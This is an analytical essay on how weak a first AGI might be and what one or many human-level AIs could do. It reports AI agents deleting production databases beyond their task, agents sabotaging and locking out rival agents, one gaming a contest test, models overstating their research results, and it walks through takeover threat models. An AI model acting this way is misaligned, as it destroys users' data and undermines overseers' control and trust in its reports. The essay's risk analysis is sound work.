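Step 5 of the argument claims only that the first AGI *may* be less able than an average adult. People who say this may have in mind something like an AI that loses money running a shop and mistakes an electrical cover for a coaster. Whether this happens depends partly on what people call AGI and partly on what "less able" means for a system that is very good at some tasks and very bad at others. Even if step 5 is true, it offers little reassurance unless the weak stage lasts a good while.

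### Where definitions set the bar

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest support for step 5. It grades AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. An *Emerging* AGI matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled human at most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A *Competent* AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile (*Expert*), reaching the 99th (*Exceptional*) and outperforming every human (*Superhuman*).

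The word "skilled" makes the Competent level harder to reach than it sounds. To be Competent at writing English, a system has to match the median adult who is fluent and literate in English. To be Competent at programming, it presumably has to match the median programmer, and most adults can't program. So an AI could beat the average adult at most tasks and still be only an Emerging AGI. A four-year-old might not reach the Emerging level, if "unskilled human" means an unskilled adult.

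By this standard, the first AGIs arrived years ago. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 at the Emerging level in September 2023, when they were still poor at mathematics and often got facts wrong. By this standard, step 5 has already come true. Those systems didn't cause a catastrophe, which slightly supports step 6, although at the time they did little except answer questions.

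Most other definitions are stricter. The table includes one from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after it reaches human level.

| Definition | What the system has to do | Can it be less able than an average adult? |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Match or slightly beat an unskilled human at most tasks | Yes |
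| Weak AGI (Aguirre) | Perform tasks at average human level, sometimes better | Hardly |
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Match the median human at most cognitive tasks | Only at a minority of tasks |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | No |
| Full AGI (Aguirre) | Do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level | No |
| AGI (Yampolskiy) | Learn anything that any agent can learn | No, it is a superintelligence |

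Two people could therefore disagree about step 5 because they define AGI differently, even if they expect the same machines in the same years. One would call a system AGI in 2023, and the other would wait until it outperformed the top human experts.

Yampolskiy imagines a company presenting a human-level AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company explains that most people can't do the multiplication either. Yampolskiy uses the story to distinguish human-level AI from AGI, but it also shows how odd a human-level machine would be. Computers have been good at arithmetic from the start, so engineers would have to deliberately give one human weaknesses.

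Yampolskiy also argues that if AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, the debate about how quickly one would lead to the other is over, because the gap is zero by definition. But this settles only how to use the word "AGI". An AI with the abilities of an average adult would not be called AGI under this definition, but it could still exist for a month or for thirty years before anything better appeared.

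*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends dropping the term AGI for policy purposes. It points out that an AI could be a national security concern and still not qualify as AGI because it couldn't fold clothes or drive a car. It suggests watching for specific abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

### Puzzles for three-year-olds

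AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, so it is hard to say whether one is "less able than an average adult". In early 2026, some of the most advanced models did worse than small children at simple picture puzzles.

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 puzzles that require very little language or knowledge. In one, the solver follows tangled lines from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to find which of three coloured bins each goes into. Others involve counting the blocks in a pile or finding the piece that fits a gap. Sixteen adults with university degrees got 94.1 percent right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7 percent, while GPT-5.2 got 34.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2 percent. When some blocks in a pile were hidden behind others, the adults always counted them correctly, but no model was right more than 20.5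 percent of the time. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had scored 92.8 percent on a set of college-level picture questions covering 30 subjects.

Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they lose details when they turn pictures into words. In the rubbish puzzle, a child follows the line with a finger, but Gemini described the route of each line at length ("curves down", "goes up to green") and switched to the wrong line at a crossing.

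The researchers also gave 20 of the puzzles to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each age group. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, a difference of about four puzzles. With so few puzzles and all the children from a single school, the exact ages don't deserve much weight. The gap between the models and the adults is much more reliable because it comes from the full set of puzzles.

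Later in 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released *Kimi K3*, whose model card gives 85.7 percent for that model and 90.5 percent for the best of the others it lists. These models could also write and run Python programs, for instance to enlarge part of a picture, so the comparison with January isn't quite fair. Still, the best model's gap with the adults had shrunk from 44 points at the start of the year to less than 4.

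Other visual tasks are still hard for AI. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent draws the floor plans of 50 apartments, one after another, using about 20 photographs of the inside of each. Random plans score 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as humans. All the other models listed, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored lower.

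At the other extreme, Genewein and colleagues list things AI systems had done by 2026 that an average adult couldn't have done. The systems had proved a result about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had long sought, and rewritten a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks. They had also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them.

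The scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which requires the full range of a well-educated adult's abilities, show the same pattern. GPT-4 scored 27 percent in total and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Apart from a few patients with brain injuries, no person has that mix of abilities. So although 57 percent taken alone suggests a rather slow adult, experience with slow adults is no guide to what such a system would do.

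### How an average can mislead

Suppose an AI has just five abilities, and 100 is the score of an average adult who has the skill in question.

| Ability | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Remembering last week's events | 20 |
| Understanding what it sees | 30 |
| Running a business | 50 |
| Judging other people's intentions | 60 |
| Finding security flaws in software | 300 |

The average is 92, so this AI is less able than an average adult and satisfies step 5. It is also three times as good as an ordinary professional at finding ways into other people's computers. If that one score rose to 400, the average would be 112 and the AI would count as above average, even though its other abilities hadn't changed. A scale that caps each ability at 100, as Hendrycks and colleagues' scale in effect does, gives an average of 52 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the dangerous improvement.

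People can infer very little about whether an AI is safe from its being below average overall, unless they also know which abilities pull the average down. A weak ability does offer protection when a harmful plan depends on it, as a long plan depends on memory. But people can often make up for a missing ability with ordinary software, as the builders of the Toronto worm did. Similarly, chess programs beat the best grandmasters well before they could judge a position as well as a grandmaster, because they could search through so many more moves.

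Waiting for the weak abilities to catch up makes the problem worse. Suppose all five scores grow at the same percentage rate, and a cautious company won't call its system AGI until the lowest score reaches 100. By the time memory has improved fivefold, from 20 to 100, the skill at finding security flaws will have risen from 300 to 1,500. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for AGI at the median human, but they still conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks when it qualifies, because current models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough.

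The order in which an AI gains its abilities therefore matters more than its average ability. Morris and colleagues worry about a system that learns a great deal about chemical engineering before it learns to reason well about ethics. They give the child argument some support, since they think that risks below the Expert level come mostly from how people use AI, including misuse, and that the most extreme risks are most likely to appear at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. But they also note that an Emerging AGI may reach the Competent or Expert level at some tasks, and that people may give it more autonomy for those tasks. This is sensible for most kinds of work, but it means that an AI's owners will usually use its best abilities and keep it away from tasks it would do no better than a child.

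### How long an AI might stay below average

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a beginner's introduction that loosely follows Bostrom's arguments, includes a scenario with a made-up intelligence scale. A chimpanzee scores 30, the "village idiot" 60, an average human 100 and Einstein 200. If AI gained two points a year, it would take 20 years to get from the village idiot to the average human, and another 50 to reach Einstein. People would have decades to get used to AI systems less intelligent than themselves.

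Alexander suspects this scale is wrong, for a reason the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already given. People spend their lives among other people, so they notice small differences between them and imagine dull and brilliant humans at opposite ends of a scale. On a scale that also included mice and chimpanzees, Yudkowsky argued, all humans would be close together. Evolution took about 50 million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees, but only about 5 million from there to humans, and the difference between an average person and Einstein is ordinary variation within a species. Alexander's revised scale moves chimpanzees up to 60 and puts the village idiot at 90, the average human at 98 and Einstein at 100. At two points a year, AI would take four years to get from the village idiot to the average human and one more to reach Einstein.

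In another of Alexander's scenarios, some AI systems show vaguely human abilities at the level of a young child by 2047. In late 2065 they are still less intelligent than a smart adult, and in 2066 they are far more intelligent than Einstein. He took these dates from the history of the board game Go and added fifty years. In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old, but only with a head start of 11 stones. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. By March 2016 the program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

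In this scenario, people would have 18 years to observe childlike AI, about as long as a human childhood. Those who expected this period to give fair warning would still be surprised, because 18 harmless years would be almost no evidence about whether AI would be dangerous in the nineteenth.

AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, has studied how long AI took to cross the human range in particular tasks. AI took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to better than any human in chess, and at least 30 years in Go. In recognising objects in photographs, it took only about 3 years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

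These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in *AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that computers tend to become much better than people very soon after they reach human level at a task. Its examples are long division and chess. Chess programs did become much better than humans once they had beaten the champion, but before that they spent decades between the level of a beginner and that of a grandmaster. An AI with below-average general ability might also stay at that level for decades.

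But the chess figure is a length of time, which depends on how fast the technology is moving. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold each year for six decades, which amounts to a factor of roughly 190,000 over 30 years. They estimate that *effective* computing power, which also takes account of higher spending and more efficient algorithms, now grows about tenfold each year. At that rate, a factor of 190,000 takes a little over five years. The comparison is rough, since Go and chess programs also improved because people had better ideas. Still, it suggests that the decades AI spent within the human range in the twentieth century are a poor guide to how long it will spend there in this one.

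Progress in 2025 and 2026 fits the shorter times better. The picture puzzles took less than a year, and within nine months Anthropic's models went from rarely to usually succeeding at installing a model on a captured machine. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with six other record-holders in between. The index doesn't show where an average adult would score. But if AI became hard to improve around the human level, the scores should flatten somewhere, and they didn't over these ten months.

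AI has improved more slowly at running a shop than at mathematics, so there is probably no single period during which it is "below average". It will stop being below average at mathematics before it does at shopkeeping.

### Weak overall but good at building AI

The weak stage would be even shorter if the AI could help to end it. Yudkowsky coined the term *seed AI* for a system that may be weak overall but is good enough at designing AI to improve its own design. Bostrom compares this with Turing's child machine, which would gain knowledge but keep more or less the same design. Neither children nor adults can redesign themselves like this, so comparing the AI with people gives no guidance here.

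Alexander describes how such a process might run away. In a slightly simplified version of his example, an AI makes its first breakthrough in AI design after nine days, and each breakthrough makes it faster, so that the next one takes a tenth less time. The waiting times are 9 days, 8.1 days, 7.3 days and so on. Even an endless series of them adds up to only

$$\frac{9}{1 - 0.9} = 90 \text{ days.}$$

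In reality, some physical limit would stop the process before then. The example also assumes that every breakthrough is as easy as the last. If each one instead takes $h$ times as much work as the one before, each waiting time is $0.9h$ times the previous one. If the work grows by 5 percent each time, the whole series still takes only about 164 days. If it grows by 12 percent, the waiting times get slowly longer and there is no explosion. The dividing line is about 11 percent.

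Nobody knows which side of that line AI research falls on. Genewein and colleagues say progress depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the effort that research requires, and they note that this is hard to measure so early. Human researchers can also slow progress. If AI did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 20 percent at their usual speed, research would go only five times as fast, which would be a huge change but wouldn't turn a childlike AI into a superintelligence within days.

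Faster hardware doesn't remove the need for a good designer either. Alexander notes that the fastest supercomputer of 2016 was about two hundred times as powerful as the machine that ran AlphaGo, so a human-level AI that moved from one to the other could think two hundred times as fast. But a four-year-old who thought two hundred times as fast would still have a four-year-old's thoughts.

The most direct test of whether current AI could be a seed AI is *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch AI asked models to invent a method for training AI that was as good as a recent human invention they hadn't seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that made their results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better without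 fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

Fable 5 held the record on Epoch AI's general index in June 2026 but made almost no progress on this task. This counts against the idea of a seed AI that is weak at everything else, because it suggests that inventing new ways to train AI is one of the harder abilities to acquire and that an otherwise childlike system would not develop it by chance.

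The evidence on the other side comes from the speed of progress in AI companies. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for the *pretraining loss* of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen (here, OpenAI's own code). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas for how models improve with size would have predicted a slowdown.

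METR's calculation shows that progress sped up, but not how much of the speedup was due to AI. More computers, better data or a few good human ideas could have had the same effect, and the figures come from a single company. AI has clearly contributed in some cases. Genewein and colleagues mention systems that found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a language model's computing time, and that improved computer chip circuits. They also think it plausible that current models already help create training data for the next ones.

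These findings are compatible, because Epoch AI tested models that worked alone, whereas OpenAI's models improve through the combined work of people, AI systems and enormous numbers of chips. A model that is poor at inventing can still save the people it works with a great deal of time. So by late 2026 there was no good evidence of a seed AI that could improve itself without people. But an AI that can't do this can still shorten the period when AI is weak, as long as it is useful to the people building its successor.

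### What a weak start is worth

Step 5 is true in the sense that matters for the argument. If general intelligence comes in degrees, an AGI can be less able than an average adult, and the first ones were, by the most lenient definition. It is less likely that any AGI will be below average at everything. Language models' abilities have always been uneven, and developers have no reason to hold back an AI's best abilities until the others catch up.

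A human child stays weak for years because bodies and brains grow slowly, and nobody can speed that up. For an AI, the length of the weak stage depends mostly on what developers decide to do. *Safe Baby AGI* suggests that a careful laboratory could hold a system back at a childlike stage, but other laboratories would not have to follow. Alexander notes that only about ten years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, anyone could have a chess program just as good. Costs now fall faster than they did then. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a fixed AI task gets at least four times cheaper each year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost less than a thousand dollars in ten years.

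The weak stage is still useful. Developers can find out how a system fails while its failures do little harm, and practise supervising it before it can outwit them. They learn less from this if the abilities they are worried about arrive late and quickly, as strong play did in Go. A weak first AGI makes people safer later only if they use the time it gives them to prepare for a stronger one.

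## What a single AI of ordinary ability could do

The simplest case to consider is a single AGI of modest ability that has no copies and cannot redesign itself. Its nearest human equivalent is one person with an internet connection. Most people never seriously harm anyone, though some commit fraud or murder, and nobody has ever taken over the world.

### Why nobody has taken over the world

*How dangerous is human-level AI?*, a LessWrong post, examines the reasons for this and whether each would also stop an AI. Its hypothetical AI understands the world and plans about as well as a person. It has some goal, such as making paperclips, and chooses whatever action it expects to produce the most paperclips.

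| What holds people back | Would it hold back the AI? |
|---|---|
| Most people don't want to rule everyone else | No, unless its goal happens to rule this out |
| The effort would be exhausting | Probably not, though designers might build in something similar |
| They could lose their lives, freedom or families | Perhaps, if it expects to fail |
| They lack the skill or the starting resources | Quite possibly, depending on its access |
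| They can die at any time | Yes at first, because deleting its files is easier than killing a person |
| They can't redesign their own brains | For a while, because it would have to match the engineers who build AI |
| Rivals seize most opportunities first | Yes, so it would earn only about average returns |
| They do better by living in peace with others | Unclear, because it would struggle to make a deal with people who can switch it off |

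The post's answers on dying and on redesign depend partly on copying. An AI with copies could survive losing one and could test changes on another. Without copies, it is in some ways more fragile than a person. A fugitive can move to another city under a false name, but a lone AI runs on a computer whose owner knows where to find it.

An AI of human ability that killed everyone would also not last long, according to the post, because it would have to keep the electricity on and replace broken hard drives by itself. A paperclip-making AI that understood this would have reason to keep people alive, at least until it had built something to replace them.

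The AI differs most from people in its motives. Many people want others to have a say in what happens, and many of the rest would rather relax. The risk of failure might still deter an AI that lacked those motives. In the post's example, the AI knows that its engineers will shut it down at the end of the year and that it can make 100,000 paperclips by then. It may do best to make them rather than risk an earlier shutdown.

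That depends on how big the prize is, though. Suppose a successful takeover would let it make a trillion paperclips, while a failed attempt would leave it with none. An AI that cared only about the expected number would attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success was above

$$\frac{100{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \text{one in ten million.}$$

An AI that only wanted to fill this year's order would never try. So risk restrains an AI with limited goals much better than one with unlimited goals. The post says it is unclear how many human-level AIs would think of this kind of argument or accept it. Current language models don't seem to maximise anything so single-mindedly, although the vending machine tests suggest an owner can push them in that direction.

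The post also argues that an AI would probably think of taking over the world long before it could do so. Anyone can imagine owning every shop on Earth, but hardly anyone could run more than a few. Similarly, an AI might see that world domination would be useful but out of reach. This could give people some time to notice such thoughts while they were still harmless.

Readers of the post added two obstacles that have little to do with intelligence, the first of which is luck. A commenter suggests that an ambitious person or AI might face a thousand small obstacles, each with a 1 percent chance of ending the attempt. The chance of passing them all would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. Even if a thousand AIs each made a separate attempt, the chance that any succeeded would be only about 4 percent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the careers of dictators, who look unstoppable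 afterwards but had many equally ambitious rivals at the start.

The other obstacle is that human power comes almost entirely from other humans. Empires grew over generations, through the actions of millions of people who believed in them. No position of world dictator exists, so a single AI would have to create one and then get everyone to obey.

The post calls human-level AI "already dangerous", because individual humans can be dangerous and an AI has some significant advantages over them. But it also says that such an AI could be more or less dangerous than an individual person, depending on its circumstances, and that a small change could decide whether it escapes. According to the post, the risk is likely to rise steeply with ability, possibly even within the upper part of the human range.

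Without copying and self-improvement, the AI loses the biggest advantages on the post's list. It still doesn't get tired, and it may have a goal that no human would have, but these traits make it unusual, not very powerful.

### Byrnes's argument about an exceptional person

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that an AGI with the abilities of an "ambitious intelligent charismatic methodical human" and radically nonhuman motives could very plausibly kill everyone, even if it could neither copy nor improve itself. He was commenting on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, a post that is mainly about large numbers of fast AGI copies.

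Byrnes thinks it is at least borderline possible for one person with the right talents to arrange the release of a new disease far deadlier than COVID-19, or to trick a nuclear power into starting a war. In his view, humanity has survived largely because the people with these talents don't want to kill everyone. An AI might have the same talents without that reluctance. Byrnes adds that the danger grows each year as technology advances, especially biotechnology.

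Byrnes answers the objection that one AI couldn't defeat all of humanity by arguing that humanity might not know it was in a fight. Joseph Stalin would have lost a battle against everyone else in his country, but he ended up ruling them. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico, the local population vastly outnumbered his force. He allied with some local peoples, later betrayed them and came to dominate the region.

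These examples show that one person can gain power over millions of others, but neither man worked alone or started with nothing. Stalin rose through a party that already controlled the state, and Cortés brought soldiers and gained many thousands of local allies. Their supporters expected to benefit from victory, whereas an AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to hide that aim from every person who helped it.

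Another commenter objected that many capable people have patiently tried to wipe out some group of humans, and very few have succeeded. Someone replied that the few successes are a much better reason for pessimism than the failures are for optimism. The reply has some merit, because humanity could not recover from even one successful attempt to kill everyone. However, the people who came closest to destroying whole groups usually had the support of a government or an army, so their record is weak evidence of what one individual can do.

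Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* has the same problem. It cites past genocides to argue that once somebody controls a population, killing it is easy even with simple technology. This may well be true, but a single AI of ordinary ability would first have to gain control, and almost every would-be conqueror has failed to do that.

Byrnes also says that hardly anyone, and perhaps nobody, with those four qualities has ever tried to kill all of humanity, so we can't take reassurance from history. There is a little evidence about who might want to, though. The Irregular Warfare Initiative counts the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo among terrorist groups with apocalyptic ambitions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists others who might want to end humanity, including extreme environmentalists and people who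 believe that extinction is the only way to end suffering.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, a great deal of money and trained scientists. It tried to make biological weapons and failed. Its most notorious attack, with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed more than a dozen people. One cult doesn't prove much, and the technology available today is better. Still, the cult had the motive and far more resources than one person, and it came nowhere near killing everyone. So a lack of people who want to kill everyone can't be the only thing that has kept humanity alive.

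RAND, a research organisation that often works on national security, studied how hard it would be to cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers found that AI could possibly cause extinction but that it would be extremely difficult, and that pandemics were a bigger threat than nuclear war.

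A catastrophe would be much easier to cause than extinction. A disease that killed one person in a thousand would kill about eight million people without threatening humanity's survival. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports RAND's view that AI could cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make the decisions. Those conditions concern motive and access, and an AI could meet them without exceptional intelligence.

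Even if Byrnes is right, his argument has little bearing on a below-average AI, because the person he describes is so unusual. Suppose one adult in ten has the necessary ambition, and the same goes for intelligence, charisma and method. If the four qualities were independent, only one adult in 10,000 would have them all. Byrnes doesn't count toddlers or today's language models as AGI. He says those models can't, for example, found a company on their own and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. The AI that ran a shop in San Francisco fell far short of that, since it lost money.

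An AI as intelligent as a person might also lack the ambition to gain power. According to another comment on the post, evolution favoured humans who could make long-term plans to gain power over others, whereas the training of early AGIs may not. Developers do train agents to finish long tasks, which takes some of the same planning skills, but an agent that can carry out a long plan won't necessarily come up with one of its own.

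### Accidents

An AI needs much less ability to do local damage, and it doesn't need a hostile aim. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, an AI agent at PocketOS, which handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and its backups on 24 April 2026. The agent, which came from the company Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in a *staging environment*, a copy of PocketOS's software for testing changes.

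Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent had found an access token, which works like a password, in a file on the user's computer. Railway offers tokens that work for only one project, but this one gave access to everything in the customer's account. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it concluded that a deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

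People who deleted something through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's servers, where deletions took effect at once. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the accident caused a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway says it later recovered all the data, and it has extended the 48-hour delay to commands like the agent's.

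Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, although Abdelwahab admits that the company's own design made it too easy to create an overly powerful token. A new employee with the same token could have made the same mistake. But Abdelwahab says a person usually knows why they are running a command and tends to stop and ask for help when something goes wrong, while an agent often carries on.

Opus 4.6's success in Palisade's break-in tests showed that it was not a weak model. It had more technical skill than most adults, but in this case it was less cautious than a sensible beginner.

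Other users have reported similar accidents. Wright (2026), in *Developers Claim OpenAI’s New AI Model is Going Rogue and Deleting Files*, describes complaints about GPT-5.6, including one from a developer who said it had deleted his entire live database. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At more than 400 files a second, thousands would be gone before a person could notice and stop it. This speed can make a single agent of modest judgement more dangerous than a careless human.

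*Agents of Chaos* presents eleven case studies in which AI agents caused trouble by misjudging what people wanted, who was in charge or how strongly to react. Some obeyed people who were not their owners. One agent was trying to keep a piece of information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program and never properly checked whether the information was gone.

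### Three agents with conflicting instructions

An agent can also do damage deliberately even though its owner doesn't want any harm. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment based on something the company had seen in real use. The researchers told three agents, all running on the same Claude model, to rewrite a piece of software, each in a different new programming language, and didn't tell any of them about the others. They watched the agents for four hours, and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

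The tasks were harmless, but only one agent could succeed. Agents running on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began sabotaging the others' work and protecting their own, and some disguised what they were doing. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out of the system, and in other runs all but one gave up.

Some groups worked out that they had conflicting orders. They apologised, removed the harmful programs they had written and asked a human to decide. Mythos 5, one of the more advanced models in the experiment, reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours.

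Despite that difference, Anthropic found no simple pattern of more capable models being safer. Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals first and made peace afterwards. A more capable agent can use force more quickly, so a person may have less time to prevent it, even if the agent later makes peace.

A truce did not always give the users what they wanted, either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The other two agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

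The experiment showed that an ordinary work instruction plus an obstacle can create a motive for sabotage, even in agents that didn't want power or dislike their colleagues when they started. It didn't measure how often this happens in real companies. The experiment ran on isolated machines, and all three agents used the same model, which may have made them misunderstand one another in the same way.

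### Strongest skill or average ability

People often argue that how dangerous an AI is depends on its strongest relevant skill and its access, whatever its average ability. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* supports a version of this claim. It predicts that the first risks to society as a whole will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else, and it compares such a system to a toddler with a gun. For example, an expert who wanted to develop a biological weapon would need only a model that was good at biology.

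Even a program with no intelligence can do enormous harm. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. Airlines stopped flying, hospitals cancelled operations and banks stopped processing payments. The accident caused more than $5 billion in damage. The disruption spread so widely because a huge number of important computers installed the update automatically.

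The claim works best for harm that takes only one step. Deleting a database takes one command, so an agent's poor memory or bad business sense doesn't protect the database. A takeover would require many different steps, and there the weakest skill can matter most. Suppose a plan has $n$ necessary stages, and $q_i$ is the chance that the AI completes stage $i$ if everything before it has worked. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

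$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n,$$

which can't be higher than the smallest of the $q$'s. Imagine an AI that has to break into a computer system, raise money, recruit helpers, keep its plan secret and stick to it for a year. If it has a 99 percent chance of managing the break-in but only a 20 percent chance at each of the other four stages, its overall chance is about 0.16 percent. Becoming a perfect hacker would barely change that. Doubling its skill at keeping secrets would double it.

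So an AI with uneven abilities could be very dangerous in a single act but nearly incapable of carrying out a long campaign. This supports the view that the weaknesses of current systems are somewhat reassuring. It also agrees with Transformer, which accepts that a loss of control does depend on AGI.

But the AI may not have to complete every stage itself. In the biological weapon example, the human expert has the motive, the laboratory and the ability to recover when something goes wrong, and the model only fills a gap in the expert's knowledge. An AI's weak skills protect people much less when it works with a human who is good at what it does badly. The argument about narrow systems is therefore mostly about misuse, since these systems don't need general intelligence themselves but rely on a user who has it.

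Accidents don't fit the claim very well either. The forum post *AGI risk* distinguishes between harm by systems too stupid to do what people ask and harm by systems that are too smart. The AI Incident Database classifies the PocketOS case under a lack of capability or robustness, and a wiser agent would presumably have asked before deleting anything. But the accident also required skill, because a truly incompetent agent would never have found the token or worked out how to use it.

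Before giving an AI access to something, its owner needs to know what the AI does best and how badly it could misunderstand the job, because an AI can be good in one respect and terrible in the other.

### How far one ordinary AI could get

A single AI of ordinary ability could clearly cause local damage, since single AI agents already do, even though they are less capable than an average adult in several important ways.

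A single AI of ordinary ability could cause a catastrophe, but only under unusual conditions. It might be ordinary overall but have an exceptional skill in a field such as virology or computer security, and an accomplice who wanted to use it. Or somebody might put it in charge of a system that millions of people depend on, where one bad command could do as much damage as the CrowdStrike update or more. An AI with no such skill, no accomplice and only a normal office worker's access would probably be no more likely than the office worker to cause a catastrophe.

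A single AI of ordinary ability probably could not take over the world. A commenter on *The Bullseye Framework*, a forum post against the idea of AI doom, argues that the chance of any person or AI doing so depends mostly on how capable it is compared with everyone else. Such an AI would face billions of people with similar or greater ability, some of whom run armies, banks and data centres, and they would have other AI systems to help them. It would need a long run of good luck, and its owner could end the attempt at any point by deleting one set of files.

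## What many copies of a human-level AI could do

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument, in the Cold Takes blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), builds on the fact that deleting one set of files will stop a lone AI but does little against a hundred million copies spread over many computers.

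Setting aside why AI systems would want to bring down civilisation, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to do so using only the internet. People on Earth would have good reason to worry, even if nobody on the other planet was a genius.

### Three hundred million copies

It takes far more computing power to train an AI model than to run one copy of it. Once the training is over, the developer can use the same computers to run copies. If training took $C$ operations in total, and one copy needs $r$ operations per second, then the same amount of computing can run

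$$N = \frac{C}{r \times 31{,}500{,}000}$$

copies for a year each, because a year has about 31.5 million seconds.

In his footnotes, Karnofsky assumes $10^{30}$ operations for training and $10^{14}$ operations per second for each copy. Dividing the first by the second gives $10^{16}$ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. So the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year. If the training had taken three months, the same machines could run four times as many copies at once.

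Three hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the number of people who worked for Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one. Their number might soon reach billions.

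Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain and other biological yardsticks to estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need. He chose a case in which such an AI arrives fairly soon, around 2036. He thought the report's central assumptions would give even more copies, but later.

The United States has about 342 million people, along with land, factories and an army, and has never come close to conquering the rest of the world. A population of 300 million therefore isn't enough by itself, and the argument depends on further growth, close cooperation or some special advantage of being an AI. Karnofsky also suggests that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader, which are well above those of an average adult.

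### The same sum with newer figures

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Karnofsky assumed a training run 2,000 times larger. If each copy still needed $10^{14}$ operations per second, the number of operations used to train Grok 4 would be enough to run only about 160,000 copies for a year.

But today's models need less computation than that. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, and that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. A copy of GPT-5 that "thought" at this speed would need 1 to 5 trillion operations per second, 20 to 120 times less than Karnofsky's figure. The same calculation then gives 3 to 19 million copies.

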